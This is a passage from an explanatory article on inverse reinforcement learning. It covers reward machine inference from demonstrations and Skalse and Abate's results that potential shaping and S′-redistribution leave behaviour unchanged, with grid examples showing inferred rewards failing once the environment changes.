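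- She knows the agent's exact action probabilities after every possible history of up to |S| × u² labels, where |S| is the number of environment states.

Under these assumptions, the algorithm returns a machine that is *policy-equivalent* to the true one. This means that an agent optimising either machine in this environment would choose its actions with the same probabilities after every history, however long.

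The proof resembles the argument that bounds the length of tests for Mealy machines. When the true machine and the learned one run side by side in the environment, there are at most |S| × u² combinations of an environment state and two machine states. The agent can reach any reachable combination within that many steps, because cutting the loops out of a longer route doesn't change where the route ends. So if a pair of histories exposes a mistake in the learned machine, a pair within the limit does too.

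For the patrol task, with 16 squares and a four-state machine, the theorem gives a history length of 256 labels, but six were enough in the experiment. The solver found six machines, all the same as the true one apart from the names of their states. Adding a hallway between the rooms required longer histories, because the robot's route to room C became A, hallway, B, hallway, C. With histories of nine labels, the algorithm again recovered the machine. It also recovered a machine for stacking three blocks in a given order of configurations.

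The fourth experiment had a different result. The robot had to reach stacking configuration a and then b, without passing through a bad configuration d. Success earned a reward of 1 at every step from then on. Passing through d earned 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. In both cases, later actions did not affect the reward, so the robot moved at random, and its behaviour after success looked exactly like its behaviour after failure. The solver found more than 1,000 consistent structures when allowed up to four machine states. With three, it found a single structure up to renaming, which was smaller than the true machine.

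No further data from this environment would recover the true machine, because the observer already has the exact probabilities. Real demonstrations can only approximate those probabilities, so more of them would improve the estimate, but Shehab and colleagues leave open how many are needed. The bonus for randomness also helps the observer, because it makes the agent try every action, including mistakes, and so shows what the agent does after them.

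A successor paper, *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026), drops the assumption that the observer knows the labels and shows what trajectory data is sufficient without them. It also lets the learner ask for extensions of particular trajectories, which reduces the data it needs.

### Which rewards produce the same behaviour?

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, determine exactly how much a policy reveals about the reward. Let R(s, a, s′) be the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′. Two changes to R are invisible in the behaviour of the agents considered so far:

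- *Potential shaping* picks any function Φ of the state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward.
- *S′-redistribution* changes the rewards for the possible outcomes of an action but keeps their average the same.

They prove that, for agents that maximise causal entropy, two reward functions have the same optimal policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping and S′-redistribution. This holds for any transition probabilities, discount factor γ and randomness weight α > 0, where the shaping uses the same γ and the redistribution uses the same transition probabilities.

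The proof is short. Let E stand for the average over the next state s′. The agent's values satisfy

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] and V(s) = α ln Σₐ e^(Q(s, a)/α)

and it takes action a with probability e^((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α). Suppose that R₁ and R₂ lead to the same probabilities. Then Q₁ − V₁ = Q₂ − V₂ for every state and action. With Φ = V₁ − V₂, this gives Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s). Solving the first equation for the average reward under R₂ gives

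E[R₂] = Q₂ − γE[V₂(s′)] = Q₁ − Φ(s) − γE[V₁(s′) − Φ(s′)] = E[R₁ + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)]

So R₂ has the same average as R₁ after potential shaping, and the two then differ only by S′-redistribution. Conversely, if the rewards are related in this way, Q₁ − Φ and V₁ − Φ solve the equations for R₂. These equations have only one solution, so both rewards give the same action probabilities.

Potential shaping can change what the block-stacking robot is rewarded for without changing its behavior. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step, starting with the one that completes the task, has a discounted total of 10. Setting Φ to 10 after success and to 0 before it turns this stream into a single reward of 10 on completion and nothing afterward. The observer therefore can't tell from the robot's behavior whether it is rewarded for being in the finished state or for reaching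 it.

An agent that always picks the best action reveals even less. If it prefers A to both B and C, its choices don't show whether it prefers B to C. The noisy agent in the theorem does show this, because it picks better actions more often.

### When all candidates recommend the same behaviour

This ambiguity is harmless if an observer only wants to reproduce the behaviour in the environment where she watched the agent, since any of the remaining rewards will do. For the noisy agent, all remaining rewards even rank all policies in the same order. S′-redistribution leaves every policy's expected reward unchanged, and potential shaping changes it by the same amount for every policy, because the added terms cancel from one step to the next and leave only −Φ of the starting state.

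The reply fails when the environment changes. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a slippery grid in which a move to the right leads right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other moves slip in the same way. The following numbers give rewards of the kind they describe:

| Actual movement | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| straight right | 1 | −1 |
| diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| straight left | −1 | 1 |
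| diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery grid, choosing "right" earns an average of 1 under both rewards, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. Choosing "left" earns −1, and "up" and "down" earn 0. An observer therefore cannot tell R₁ from R₂, however many demonstrations they watch. If the floor then dries so that every move goes straight, the best move is right under R₁ and left under R₂.

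Skalse and Abate prove that something like this is possible whenever the transition probabilities differ at all. In that case, some action in some state has outcomes whose probabilities differ between the two environments. We can choose extra rewards for those outcomes that average 0 in the old environment and 1 in the new one. Adding any multiple of these to a candidate reward makes no difference in the old environment, so the resulting rewards all fit everything the observer saw. In the new environment, a large positive multiple makes the action extremely attractive, and a large negative multiple makes it extremely unattractive.

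A change in the discount factor has a similar effect. Suppose an agent can go to its destination directly or through a stopover, and potential shaping with γ = 0.9 gives the stopover a Φ of 100. The agent gains 90 on arrival at the stopover and loses 100 one step later, which is discounted to 90, so the two cancel. If the shaping rewards stay the same but the discount factor becomes 0.95, the loss is discounted to 95, and the stopover lowers the agent's return by 5. If Φ is −100 instead, the stopover raises the return by 5.

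These theorems allow any reward function, including odd ones such as R₂ that nobody is likely to want. Considering only a short list of sensible formulas might avoid the problem, but isn't guaranteed to. In the grid with 16 paths, suppose that the tiles at (2,0) and (0,2) are blue. After two moves the agent is on one of these or on the lava, so every path that avoids the lava crosses a blue tile and every other path misses both. The formulas F yellow ∧ F blue and F yellow ∧ G ¬lava therefore allow the same two paths and get the same score from any set of demonstrations. A preference for formulas with fewer distinct subformulas would choose the one about blue tiles, which has five, over the one about lava, which has six.

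If the lava moves to (1,0) and only the blue tile at (2,0) remains, the agent must cross the lava to reach the tile, so no path satisfies both formulas. An observer who had settled on the blue formula would send the agent through the lava.

The observer may also be wrong about how the agent makes decisions. Skalse and Abate show that a wrong estimate of the noisy agent's α is harmless if the observer only needs to rank policies correctly in the same environment. No other mistake in the model is harmless in this sense, and even a slightly wrong discount factor or transition probability can lead to a very different reward.

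According to Skalse and Abate, Haoyang Cao and colleagues showed in 2021 that watching an agent in several environments can reduce the ambiguity. In the grid with the moved lava, a reliable agent's first move decides between the two formulas, because the agent goes right if it wants the blue tile and up if it wants to avoid the lava.
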